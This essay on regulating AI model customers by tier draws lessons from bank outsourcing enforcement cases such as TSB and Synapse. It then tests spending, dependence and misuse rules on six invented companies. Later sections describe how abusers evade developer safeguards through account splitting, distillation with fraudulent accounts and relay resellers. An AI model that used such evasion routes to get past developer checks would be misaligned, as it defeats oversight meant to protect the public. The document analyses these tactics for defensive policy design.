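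Backups also carry a risk that bank regulators rarely have to consider. An integrator could protect itself against losing access to its main model by keeping a copy of a downloadable one, which no developer can take back. But the backup may refuse far fewer dangerous requests, so if the assistant switches to it, people could be using a product that nobody has tested for misuse. Any test of safeguards should therefore cover the backup too. This makes backups more expensive, which is another reason to require them only where many people would suffer without one.

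## Enforcing the tiers: the record in banking

If companies lose nothing by ignoring the duties of their tier, only those that would have behaved well anyway will comply. Banking regulators have published enough cases to show who usually pays, how much and how soon. The table lists eight, with the delay measured from the failure or, where there was no single accident, from the examination that uncovered the problem.

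| Firm or person | Failure | Sanction | Who bore it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raphaels Bank (UK) | A card processor's outage, December 2015 | £1.9 million fine, May 2019 | The bank | 3 years 5 months |
| TSB (UK) | A botched move to a new IT platform, April 2018 | £48.65 million fine, December 2022 | The bank | 4 years 8 months |
| TSB's chief information officer (UK) | Weak checks on the platform's supplier | £81,620 fine, April 2023 | The officer personally | 5 years |
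| Capital One (US) | Poor risk checks before a move to the cloud in 2015; a hack in 2019 | $80 million penalty, August 2020 | The bank | About 5 years from the move, about 1 from the hack |
| Morgan Stanley (US) | Careless disposal of data-centre hardware, 2016 | $60 million penalty, October 2020 | Two of its banks | About 4 years |
| Blue Ridge (US) | Weak money-laundering controls, including over fintech partners | Limits on fintech business, January 2024 | The bank | 7 months |
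| Evolve (US) | Weak oversight of fintech partners | Limits on fintech business, June 2024 | The bank | 10 months |
| Synapse (US) | Records that did not match its banks' records; accounts frozen in May 2024 | $1 penalty, September 2025 | The bankrupt supplier | 1 year 4 months |

Seven of the eight sanctions fell on a bank or a banker. The only supplier in the table owed a dollar.

### Banks fined over their suppliers

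Raphaels was a small British bank that issued prepaid cards, including cards that employers used to pay seasonal workers. It hired card programme managers, who hired card processors to approve each payment. On Christmas Eve 2015 one processor's systems failed for more than eight hours, and 3,367 customers could not use their cards. The FCA's head of enforcement said there was "no lower standard for outsourced systems and controls", according to the Bank of England's *FCA and PRA jointly fine Raphaels Bank £1.89m for outsourcing failings* (2019).

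The processor worked mainly under a contract with the programme manager, much as a reseller's customers deal with the reseller rather than the developer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2019) reports that Raphaels relied almost entirely on programme managers to spot risks at the processors, and that its continuity plans covered only the work it did itself. The same processor had already failed in April 2014, and Raphaels had not investigated properly. The bank's written outsourcing policy repeated the regulators' general requirements but gave staff no guidance on how to identify critical services.

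On 12 November 2015, six weeks before the outage, the PRA had already fined Raphaels for earlier outsourcing failures. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives that fine as £1,278,165. The PRA increased the 2019 fine because of the repetition, but by then Raphaels had announced that it was closing down, according to FinTech Futures' *Raphaels fined £1.9m by FCA and PRA for outsourcing mismanagement*. The penalty could therefore do little to improve Raphaels, though it could still deter other banks.

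TSB's failure was much larger. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' data to a new IT platform, which immediately malfunctioned. The problems affected all its branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers, and TSB did not get back to normal until December. The Bank of England reports that TSB paid £32.7 million in redress on top of the fine, which would have been £69.5 million if it had not settled. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), the breaches began in December 2015, seven years before the fine.

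Regulators also pursued Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, who had told the board that the main supplier was ready for the move. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure TSB had enough evidence of this from the supplier. British banks must make named senior managers responsible for particular duties, including compliance with the outsourcing rules, so regulators could identify who had been in charge. Without such a rule, an organisation can more easily spread the blame so that nobody is held responsible.

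The American cases also concern the bank's own preparation. OCC (2020) penalised Capital One for moving important systems to a public cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and for being slow to fix the weaknesses. The Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) reports that the bank's internal audit had missed many of the weaknesses, and that a hack exposed the personal information of 106 million people. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes this as the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach.

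Two months later, the OCC (2020) penalised Morgan Stanley's banks over how they had closed two data centres. The banks did not take enough care in choosing and monitoring the vendor that did the work, and they had no proper inventory of the customer data on the discarded machines. In 2019 they made similar mistakes with other equipment.

These fines bear little relation to the number of people affected. Capital One's was about 75 cents for each person whose data the hacker accessed. TSB's was about £9 for each of its customers, and Raphaels' was about £560 for each customer whose card stopped working. British regulators calculate fines in several steps, and a repeat offence or an early settlement can change the result considerably. Designers of AI rules should therefore not expect fines to grow automatically with a product's reach.

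### Sponsor banks and their fintech partners

American regulators relied less on fines against sponsor banks than on restricting their business, and they acted on what examiners found without waiting for an accident.

Blue Ridge, a community bank in Virginia, signed an agreement with the OCC in August 2022 to improve its oversight of fintechs. It did not fix its controls against money laundering. An examination in June 2023 led to a consent order, a legally enforceable settlement in which the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The OCC's *Consent Order* barred Blue Ridge from taking on a new fintech, or offering new products through an existing one, until the OCC had seen the bank's checks and the proposed contract and stated in writing that it did not object.

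The order also covered the fintechs' own partners, which the OCC called "subpartners". Within ten days, Blue Ridge had to tell the regulator what criteria it used to approve end users' accounts for each fintech, so it had to account for people it reached only through two other companies. A developer that sells through resellers also lacks information about its end users, and a regulator could use the same kind of order to make it get that information.

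The OCC's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended the restrictions on 13 November 2025, after almost 22 months. Blue Ridge's chief executive, Billy Beale, told Banking Dive that the bank had hired a "completely new risk management team" and credited it for the quick release. The bank had also given up most of the business that caused the trouble. According to American Banker's *Blue Ridge, which erred with fintechs, exits consent order*, Beale said it had returned to traditional community banking.

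Blue Ridge was not an isolated case. When the order came out, Jonah Crane of the advisory firm Klaros Group predicted that every bank with a large programme of this kind would face some regulatory action within a year (American Banker, *Blue Ridge Bank has been hit with its second regulatory action*).

The next case was Evolve, a bank in Arkansas. Examiners found weaknesses in its risk management in August 2023, and a review in January 2024 found further breaches of the rules against money laundering, according to JD Supra. The Federal Reserve then ordered the bank to improve its oversight of fintechs, including its record-keeping, and barred it from taking on new fintech partners without approval (Federal Reserve, 2024). The order carried no fine, according to *Fed penalizes Evolve Bank for failing to manage fintech partnership risk* (Lang and Schroeder, 2024).

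The Federal Reserve issued its order on 14 June 2024, ten months after the first findings and five weeks after tens of thousands of people lost access to money they had deposited through Evolve's largest intermediary. The Federal Reserve said the order was independent of that intermediary's bankruptcy.

### How Synapse collapsed

The intermediary was Synapse Financial Technologies, a California company whose software connected fintech apps to banks. McWilliams (2024), the court-appointed trustee in its bankruptcy, reported that Synapse had opened accounts for about 100 fintechs and their users since 2014. When somebody paid money into a savings app, the app sent the instruction to Synapse, which told a bank to carry it out and kept track of what each saver owned.

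In 2023 Synapse made this arrangement much more complicated. It offered fintechs a "cash management program" that promised savers more deposit insurance by spreading their money across several banks. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), Synapse put the money into pooled accounts in the name of its own brokerage subsidiary. AMG National Trust Bank and others held the cash, Lineage Bank sent outgoing transfers, and Evolve still handled debit cards and received wage deposits. One saver's money could pass through three banks, and Synapse was responsible for tracking it.

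By September 2023 both Evolve and Synapse knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should, and each blamed the other. Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and hoped to sell its business that spring, but the buyer wanted the shortfall at Evolve covered first. Synapse and Evolve could not agree, and the $9.7 million sale fell through, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*.

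On 11 May 2024 Evolve lost access to the Synapse dashboard that showed customers' balances. It stopped processing transactions and froze the accounts, and Lineage did the same. People could not use their cards, receive their wages or pay their rent. About 85,000 customers of one fintech, the savings app Yotta, reported being locked out, according to Banking Dive.

Synapse handed its records to the banks on 17 May, and a week later the court appointed the trustee. The records did not match the banks' own. In June the trustee reported that the banks held about $180 million for customers who were owed $265 million. Later estimates put the gap at $60–90 million. Some people waited more than eight months to be paid, and many received less than their balance. Deposit insurance did not help because it covers bank failures, and no bank had failed.

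By the end of July 2024, Synapse's trustee knew of no reported shortfall in the ordinary deposit accounts that some customers held outside the pooled programme, according to a status report on the site of her law firm, Cravath (2024). This matters for AI resellers because the trouble was in the pooled accounts, where a bank could not tell from its own books which saver owned what.

### A lawsuit against the supplier

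Synapse held no banking licence that a regulator could restrict. The CFPB could sue anyway because American consumer law also covers "service providers" to financial companies. Under that law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The CFPB argued that savers could not have known that the balance in their app was wrong.

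By the time the court entered judgment on 12 September 2025, Synapse had been bankrupt for more than a year. The judgment imposed a $1 penalty and banned the company from selling customers' information, according to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*. The penalty allowed the CFPB to compensate victims from its Civil Penalty Fund, which holds money from fines on other companies. The fund set aside $46,248,291 for them, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*. That is between half and about three-quarters of the estimated shortfall, and some savers may never recover the rest.

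The banks have faced little public punishment over the collapse itself. Lineage accepted an FDIC consent order in June 2026, but the terms listed in PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) concern its profits, capital, problem loans and brokered deposits. In American Banker's *'Synapse engaged in unfair acts'*, Baker, a senior fellow at Columbia University, expected the CFPB to leave the banks to their main regulators because the agency was short of staff and money.

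The legal test is a useful model for downstream AI companies because regulators can apply it to companies that hold no licence. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices most American businesses, applies nearly the same test. The people deceived by phishing messages from the bank's chat window had no way to avoid the injury, and it is hard to identify any benefit from an assistant that writes such messages for strangers. A regulator could make that case against the assistant's supplier, but it would still have to prove which product the messages came from, and it could collect money only if the supplier had some left.

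### Sanctions for designated suppliers

The regimes for critical third parties give regulators some direct power over suppliers, which is meant to close the gap that Synapse exposed, but the penalties are milder than the word "critical" might suggest.

Under DORA, the EU's daily penalties apply when a supplier refuses to cooperate with its overseer, not when its service fails or it rejects a security recommendation. The maximum total is about half a per cent of a year's turnover, so a supplier with annual worldwide sales of €10 billion would pay up to about €274,000 a day and €50 million in all. It might choose to pay rather than let inspectors find a more damaging problem. However, DORA generally requires the authorities to publish these penalties, and the embarrassment could hurt the supplier more than the payment.

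The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets British regulators direct a designated supplier to do something or stop doing it, and criticise it publicly if it breaks the rules. They can also attach conditions to the services it provides to financial firms, or forbid it to provide them, but they cannot fine it.

The ban is the most powerful of these sanctions and the hardest to use. If regulators ordered a big cloud company to stop serving British banks, they would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent. The threat would be more credible to a supplier with a small market share, but regulators are less likely to designate such a supplier. They will probably rely instead on directions, public criticism and their power over the banks.

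Both regimes are too new to have an enforcement record. British oversight of suppliers began in July 2026, and the fastest British fine in the table took well over three years. The EU published its list in November 2025. A penalty under either regime by early December 2026 would have been unusually quick.

American regulators can already examine banks' suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026) describes letters from January 2026 in which banks and fintechs asked the OCC to do more of this. Banks rarely ask for more supervision, but in this case it would apply to their suppliers.

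### The American change of course in 2026

Most American bank enforcement begins long before a fine. An examiner who finds a weakness may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank must address. If the bank fails to do so, regulators can impose an order or penalty. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule that makes it harder for examiners to make these criticisms.

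The rule, which took effect on 2 November, lets examiners issue a formal criticism only in two cases: a breach of law, or a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm to the bank's finances or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses, an examiner can make only a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore. According to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026), the OCC also instructs its staff, in a new manual, to use the least intervention reasonably necessary and generally to let a bank fix a problem before they take enforcement action. The Federal Reserve has a similar focus on financial risk but still uses its own framework.

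The rule could have changed several of the cases above. The OCC penalised Capital One and Morgan Stanley for "unsafe or unsound" practices, a term that now requires actual or likely material harm to the bank's financial condition or a material risk to the insurance fund. A hack as large as Capital One's might meet that test. Morgan Stanley's discarded hardware would be harder to fit, because the danger was mostly to the customers whose data was on it. Both penalties also rested on breaches of the agencies' information security guidelines. A separate OCC proposal would stop treating a breach of its safety and soundness guidelines as a violation in itself, which could remove much of that legal basis too.

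Blue Ridge would probably have faced an order anyway, because it had broken the law on money laundering. A bank that does so systematically can still expect formal criticism under the new approach. The wording of the underlying law therefore matters much more than it did. If no statute protects outsiders, an examiner has to find a threat to the bank's own money.

Similarly, under the September proposal on third-party risk, a bank's departure from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. According to Morrison Foerster, the agencies said they wanted to "move away from overly broad, process-driven approaches" and encourage responsible innovation. They also acknowledged that some readers had taken the 2023 guidance as a reason to avoid newer companies.

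The Raphaels case partly supports their argument. The bank's board had approved an outsourcing policy and its business divisions had risk statements, but none of these documents explained what would happen when a processor stopped working. An examiner who checked only that the documents existed could have been satisfied. Banks also have limited staff, and PwC expects the new approach to let them concentrate on the problems that matter most to their finances, customers and operations.

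In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap the new limits on bank examiners, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of risks that AI makes worse (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). PwC, which broadly favours the change, also cautions that problems may become less visible to a bank's board once examiners stop raising them formally.

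Synapse is better evidence for the critics than any forecast about AI. Poor record-keeping at an intermediary looks like a process weakness until someone needs the records. The losses fell largely on savers. An examiner who found the mismatch early would have had to argue that it threatened the bank's finances, which might have been true, but the main danger was to savers. The agencies are right that paperwork can distract from risk, but limiting most criticism to the bank's own financial risk is a poor remedy when the risk is to someone else.

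That objection is stronger for misuse of AI, which may cost the company under examination nothing at all.

### Enforcement against companies without a licence

A regulator can make almost any demand of a bank because the bank needs its licence, but most API customers don't need one. If a small software company ignores a regulator, the nearest equivalent to revoking a licence is for the AI developer or cloud host to cut off the company's access to the model. The developer can do that in seconds, whereas the fines on Raphaels and TSB took years.

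Developers may hesitate to drop a customer they suspect of wrongdoing because they would lose its fees, a rival might pick up the account, and other customers might worry about being next. Slow enforcement makes keeping the customer more tempting. Suppose a developer makes a profit of £500,000 a year from a customer that it suspects of reselling access to criminals, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a regulator will ever find out. If the regulator takes four years, the developer will have made £2 million by then, so dropping the customer at the start would be more profitable only if the fine exceeded £20 million. If the regulator takes six months, any fine above £2.5 million would be enough.

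This calculation leaves out bad publicity and the developer's own scruples, which may matter a lot. It suggests that an AI regulator should put more effort into acting quickly than into raising the maximum fine. The sponsor-bank orders were the fastest in the table because examiners were already looking at the banks and did not have to wait for an accident and then reconstruct it. Regular examination of how developers vet their high-tier customers would give an AI regulator the same advantage.

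The Blue Ridge order also suggests a penalty that would work better on developers than a fine. If a developer unlocked attack code for customers without proper checks, the regulator could forbid it to unlock more accounts until its checks improved. Customers it had already vetted would keep their access, and the developer would have a reason to act quickly because it would lose new business every week. But a developer might leave the business, as Blue Ridge did, and a hospital's IT team would then lose a legitimate tool because of the developer's careless vetting. The regulator could reduce this risk by setting out in advance exactly what would end the restriction and by checking promptly when the developer said it was ready.

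If the customer itself is the problem, a ban by one developer is not enough, because the customer can open an account with another. A regulator could order every developer and cloud host in its jurisdiction to stop serving a named company, much as EU authorities can tell banks to stop using a supplier. Such an order would need to rest on strong evidence and be open to quick appeal, because it could put a small company out of business within days.

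The Synapse case shows the harm that sudden withdrawal can do. Evolve had reason to freeze the accounts, since it could no longer see the balances, but the people who suffered had done nothing wrong, and most had probably never heard of Synapse. If a developer suspended a reseller's single account because one client was sending attack code, the dental practice's booking software would stop as well. The reseller should therefore give each client a separate account with the host, so that the developer or host can stop one without stopping the rest. The accounts that Synapse had not pooled caused far less trouble because anyone could see whose they were.

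Fines work badly on companies with no money. A three-person company that has sold access to criminals may have closed by the time a regulator calculates its penalty, and a £5 million judgment against a company with no assets would recover about as much as the $1 penalty against Synapse. Regulators could require companies in the tier for dangerous capabilities to hold insurance. They could also build up a compensation fund in advance, from fines on developers or a small charge on their revenue. The CFPB could pay Synapse's victims only because other companies had already paid into its fund.

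A penalty on a person still applies after the company closes. TSB's chief information officer paid his out of his own pocket, and the notice remains public. A developer could likewise name one executive responsible for vetting high-tier customers, and a company with access to attack code could name one person responsible for its logins. In a three-person company that will usually be the founder, who could otherwise shut the business, register a new one and apply again. The developer's identity checks could then show that the founder of the new company had already been barred.

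## Testing a tiering rule on six example companies

An AI regulator can enforce only the duties assigned to a company's tier, and the same company can fall in the top or bottom tier depending on the sorting rule. The six companies below are invented, and all of them buy access to models from the same developer.

- A hospital group uses a triage assistant that reads patients' messages and marks the urgent ones for a nurse. It spends £300,000 a year on model access.
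- A ten-person biology lab designs vaccines with a model that it has fine-tuned on its own data. The developer has lifted some of the model's biology safeguards for the lab, which spends £15,000 a year.
- A coding-agent platform has 400,000 users. Its agents write software and run commands on users' computers, and users can switch off the step that asks for their approval. It spends £20 million a year.
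- A reseller passes on access to 20,000 accounts and knows only an email address and a payment card for each. It spends £6 million a year.
- A large bank has built its own customer-service assistant and closed most of its call centres. The assistant can order a replacement card once an employee approves. The bank spends £2 million a year.
- A student sells a homework app that explains school subjects, and pays the developer £600 a year.

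The spending rule puts customers that spend less than £100,000 a year in the low tier, those that spend up to £1 million in the middle tier, and those that spend more in the high tier.

The dependence rule follows the banking tests. A company is in the high tier if an outage would cut people off from a service they need and a replacement would take more than a month. It is in the middle tier if an outage would disrupt many people who could switch sooner. All other companies are in the low tier.

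The misuse rule uses the conditions proposed earlier for AI companies, plus one for resale. A company is in the high tier if the developer has lifted restrictions on dangerous capabilities for it, if it lets a model change other people's systems without a person's approval, or if it resells access to customers it has not identified. A company whose tools always need approval is in the middle tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes similar grounds for granting access to the most capable models: legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but not size.

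| Company | Spending rule | Dependence rule | Misuse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Middle | High | Low |
| Biology lab | Low | Low | High |
| Coding platform | High | Middle | High |
| Reseller | High | Middle | High |
| Large bank | High | High | Middle |
| Student's app | Low | Low | Low |

### Why the rules disagree

The hospital group gets a different tier under each rule. Its bill depends mostly on how many messages patients send. It is in the high tier for dependence because its nurses rely on the sorting, and the group would need months to test another model on real cases before trusting it with chest pain. It is in the low tier for misuse because the assistant can answer only "urgent" or "routine", so a stranger who asks it for attack code gets nothing useful.

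A sudden withdrawal is a realistic worry for such a hospital. In June 2026 Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after launching them, because a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic cut off every user because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Poor knowledge of customers therefore adds to dependence risk as well as misuse risk, because a developer that cannot tell its users apart can obey a narrow restriction only by cutting off all of them.

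The biology lab is in the low tier for spending and for dependence, since an outage would delay only its own research. The misuse rule alone puts it in the top tier. Some developers sort customers partly by size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which Nvidia promises know-your-customer screening for "users with high output needs". Such screening would cover the coding platform and probably the bank, but not the lab.

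Developers that unlock biology capabilities for customers use different criteria. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must also control the risk from its own staff, name a person responsible for this, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. A ten-person lab could meet most of these terms on paper, but the person it named might well be the one with the most access. Credentials are not enough either. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

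OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on topics with both good and harmful uses, but the models still block anything associated with weapons. The lab in the example has also fine-tuned its model, which could weaken the remaining safeguards, so the lab should stay in the high tier even if its application was flawless.

The coding platform is in the high tier for both spending and misuse, but for unrelated reasons. A rival with the same unsupervised agents but only 500 users would be in the low tier for spending and still in the high tier for misuse. The platform is only in the middle tier for dependence because it can connect another model within days and its users can move to a competitor.

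A single tier for the whole platform is crude, since only a few of its 400,000 users are likely to want dangerous help. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the blocks on security work for vetted customers, and people who use Claude through another company's platform can apply themselves. The platform then does not need to have the blocks relaxed for all its users.

The spending rule puts the reseller in the right tier, but only by luck, since its bill is large because 20,000 accounts share it. If the reseller had 300 accounts and spent £90,000, the rule would put it in the low tier, although it would know just as little about its customers. The dependence rule puts it in the middle tier because most of its customers could buy the same model elsewhere within a week. That judgment is weak, since nobody knows whether any of the 20,000 accounts runs a clinic's software.

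The bank is in the high tier for dependence because customers with a stolen card have few other ways to report the theft. Its misuse tier is lower because an employee approves each new card. If the bank removed that approval, it would move to the high tier for misuse the same day, even if its spending stayed the same.

Anthropic also separates a company's importance to the public from the danger of the model capabilities it needs. A bank, for example, can be very important without needing a model that writes attack code. Anthropic's cyber programme has three levels of access, and the highest, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for that level, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only the lowest, Defense Access.

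The three rules agree only on the student's app, and they are right about it partly because the developer restricts its generally available models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that these models block most cyber work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 also launched with almost all biology blocked and that blocked questions went to a less capable model, so a pupil asking how cells divide could have received the weaker model's answer. An update in August reduced these switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Before then, the restrictions gave the student's customers worse answers, but they also let the developer leave the student unsupervised.

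### Taking the higher of two tiers

A fourth rule could give each company the higher of its dependence and misuse tiers. This would put both the hospital and the lab in the high tier, a clear improvement on any of the three rules alone. But it would also put the platform, the reseller and the bank there, leaving only the student outside it. These six are deliberately hard cases, and most of a developer's customers probably resemble the student more than the bank. Even so, the fourth rule hardly separates the companies that most need to be told apart.

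The combined tier also doesn't show which condition produced it. If all high-tier companies had the same duties, the hospital would have to run background checks designed for people with access to attack code, and the lab would have to pay for a backup model even though no patients depend on it. A regulator that attaches separate duties to each condition would therefore need to record both tiers, listing the hospital as high for dependence and low for misuse, and the lab as the reverse.

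### What the reviews would cost

Suppose the developer has 100,000 customers, of whom 200 are dangerous, and enough reviewers for 2,000 deep reviews a year. A reviewer spends 40 hours on each, reading the application, testing the product and checking who can log in. The reviews take 80,000 hours in total, which requires about 44 staff working 1,800 hours a year.

If size is unrelated to danger, the 2,000 biggest customers, who are 2% of the total, will include about 4 of the 200 dangerous ones. A misuse test that also flagged 2,000 customers but found 80% of the dangerous ones would catch 160.

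| Whom the reviewers examine | Dangerous customers found | Share of reviews that find one | Dangerous customers missed | Hours of review for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 biggest spenders | 4 | 0.2% | 196 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 flagged by a test that finds 80% | 160 | 8% | 40 | 500 |
| 2,000 flagged by a test that finds 40% | 80 | 4% | 120 | 1,000 |

Both detection rates and the 40 hours are assumptions. The lower rate is a useful check because dangerous customers will learn what the test looks for and change their behaviour. Even at that rate, the reviewers would find 20 times as many dangerous customers as they would by reviewing the biggest spenders.

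Size might have some relation to danger. But for spending to match even the weaker misuse test, each of the 2,000 biggest customers would have to be about 33 times as likely to be dangerous as each of the others. That is hard to believe of a group made up largely of banks, retailers and software companies.

Resellers are the main exception. The developer counts the reseller as one customer, but if the reseller's 20,000 accounts were dangerous at the same rate as everyone else, about 40 of them would be. Reviewing the reseller could therefore be worth far more than reviewing a bank, if the review led the reseller to identify its customers.

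Most flags would still be wrong. At the 80% rate, 1,840 harmless companies would go through a deep review, and at the 40% rate 1,920 would. Answering questions would take up a tenth of the biology lab's staff time for a week. A flag should therefore lead to questions rather than a suspension, unless the developer has seen actual abuse.

Some companies can show that they qualify with little effort. Anthropic accepts a security testing firm's listing with a recognised industry body as evidence. A smaller firm can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest level within two days and on the next within two weeks, although high demand has delayed decisions on the second. These are waiting times, not hours of work, but the delays suggest that reviewers are already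 scarce.

The fourth rule would add companies to the review queue. Suppose 500 customers were in the high tier for dependence alone. If those customers took 500 of the 2,000 review places and reviewers filled the rest at random from the flagged companies, the reviewers would find about 120 dangerous customers instead of 160. Reviewing all 2,500 would take 100,000 hours, or about 56 staff. If health and financial regulators reviewed the 500 instead, all 2,000 places would remain for misuse reviews.

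A regulator would also want to know whether the real detection rate was nearer 80% or 40%. It could open 50 fake accounts that behaved like known abusers. A test with an 80% rate would flag about 40 of them and one with a 40% rate about 20, so the difference would be obvious. Checking unflagged customers at random would take far more work. At the 80% rate, the 98,000 unflagged customers would include 40 dangerous ones, so reviewers would need to check about 2,450 customers to expect to find one.

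### Splitting accounts

The spending rule is the easiest to cheat. The reseller could leave the high tier by splitting its £6 million across 100 accounts of £60,000, each of which would be in the low tier.

Abusers already split their work this way. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, but the average was only about 670 each, which a screen for heavy users would have missed.

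Splitting also wastes reviewers' time under the misuse rule. If each of the 200 dangerous customers opened ten accounts, those accounts would fill all 2,000 review places, even if the test never flagged a harmless company. But splitting does not help a company get more capability, because each new account starts with the normal restrictions. In Anthropic's cyber programme, an approval does not carry over to a customer's other organisations.

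One sign of splitting is similarity between accounts that should be unrelated. In one of the campaigns, Anthropic noticed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It found another campaign harder to recognise because the accounts were of several types and came through different routes. Developers and cloud hosts therefore need to share information, since each may see only a few of the accounts. Another sign is a new account that takes up a banned account's work within hours.

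### Hiding behind a reseller

The misuse rule puts the reseller in the high tier but does not identify which of the 20,000 accounts need scrutiny. Some sellers exist mainly to hide their customers. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes roughly six tenants of a Beijing office building who spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT, forwarding each request through accounts registered abroad.

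The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). In one group, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays. The developer sees only the relays, not the people using them. If it treated each relay as a customer, it would be sorting 304 companies into tiers, though most of them did not exist.

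The developer or regulator can best assess an open reseller by picking 50 requests at random and asking which customer sent each one and what that customer does. The reseller in the example could supply only 50 email addresses. The operator of a concealed relay will not answer, but investigators may be able to identify the relay by its software. Help Net Security reports that 9,456 of the first 10,867 relays ran the same freely available program, so investigators can look for servers that respond as that program does. This check would miss sellers who write their own software.

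Anthropic's rules close this route for its relaxed cyber models. A company with approved access needs a separate approval before it uses the models to serve its own customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let those customers prompt the model. Someone could get around the rule with a stolen or secretly shared login, but an honest reseller could not break it by accident.

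### Tiers that go stale

A company's tier can also become wrong without the company doing anything. When the homework app switches to a newer model, its users may gain abilities that nobody considered when the developer put the app in the low tier. The switch would not meet the EU's one-third computing threshold, because the student has not trained a model.

Launching a new model with strict blocks and loosening them later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, reduces this danger for ordinary customers. The danger is harder to reduce for vetted customers, because Anthropic gives each level of its cyber programme access to new models as they arrive. A company approved on the evidence of one model may therefore receive a much stronger one without a fresh review. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw that access if it sees breaches of its policies. A regulator could require Anthropic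 to check whether the old evidence is still good enough before giving a company access to a new model.

A yearly review would be far too slow. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the copying campaigns, the laboratory running the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to report changes to what they wrote in their applications, which is sensible but doesn't cover changes the developer makes to the model.

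Models can also change after release. The biosecurity group SecureBio regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts, some harmless and some hazardous. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most results stayed flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. That change helped users, but a similar jump in answers to hazardous prompts would be a sign that every tier based on the old safeguards needed review. Developers should therefore run such tests at least weekly and before each launch.

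Abuse cases also show whether the misuse test still works, but more slowly. If the test still found 80% of dangerous customers, about one traced case in five should involve a company it had not flagged. If half the cases came from unflagged companies, the test would probably be out of date, even if reviewers were catching as many people as before.
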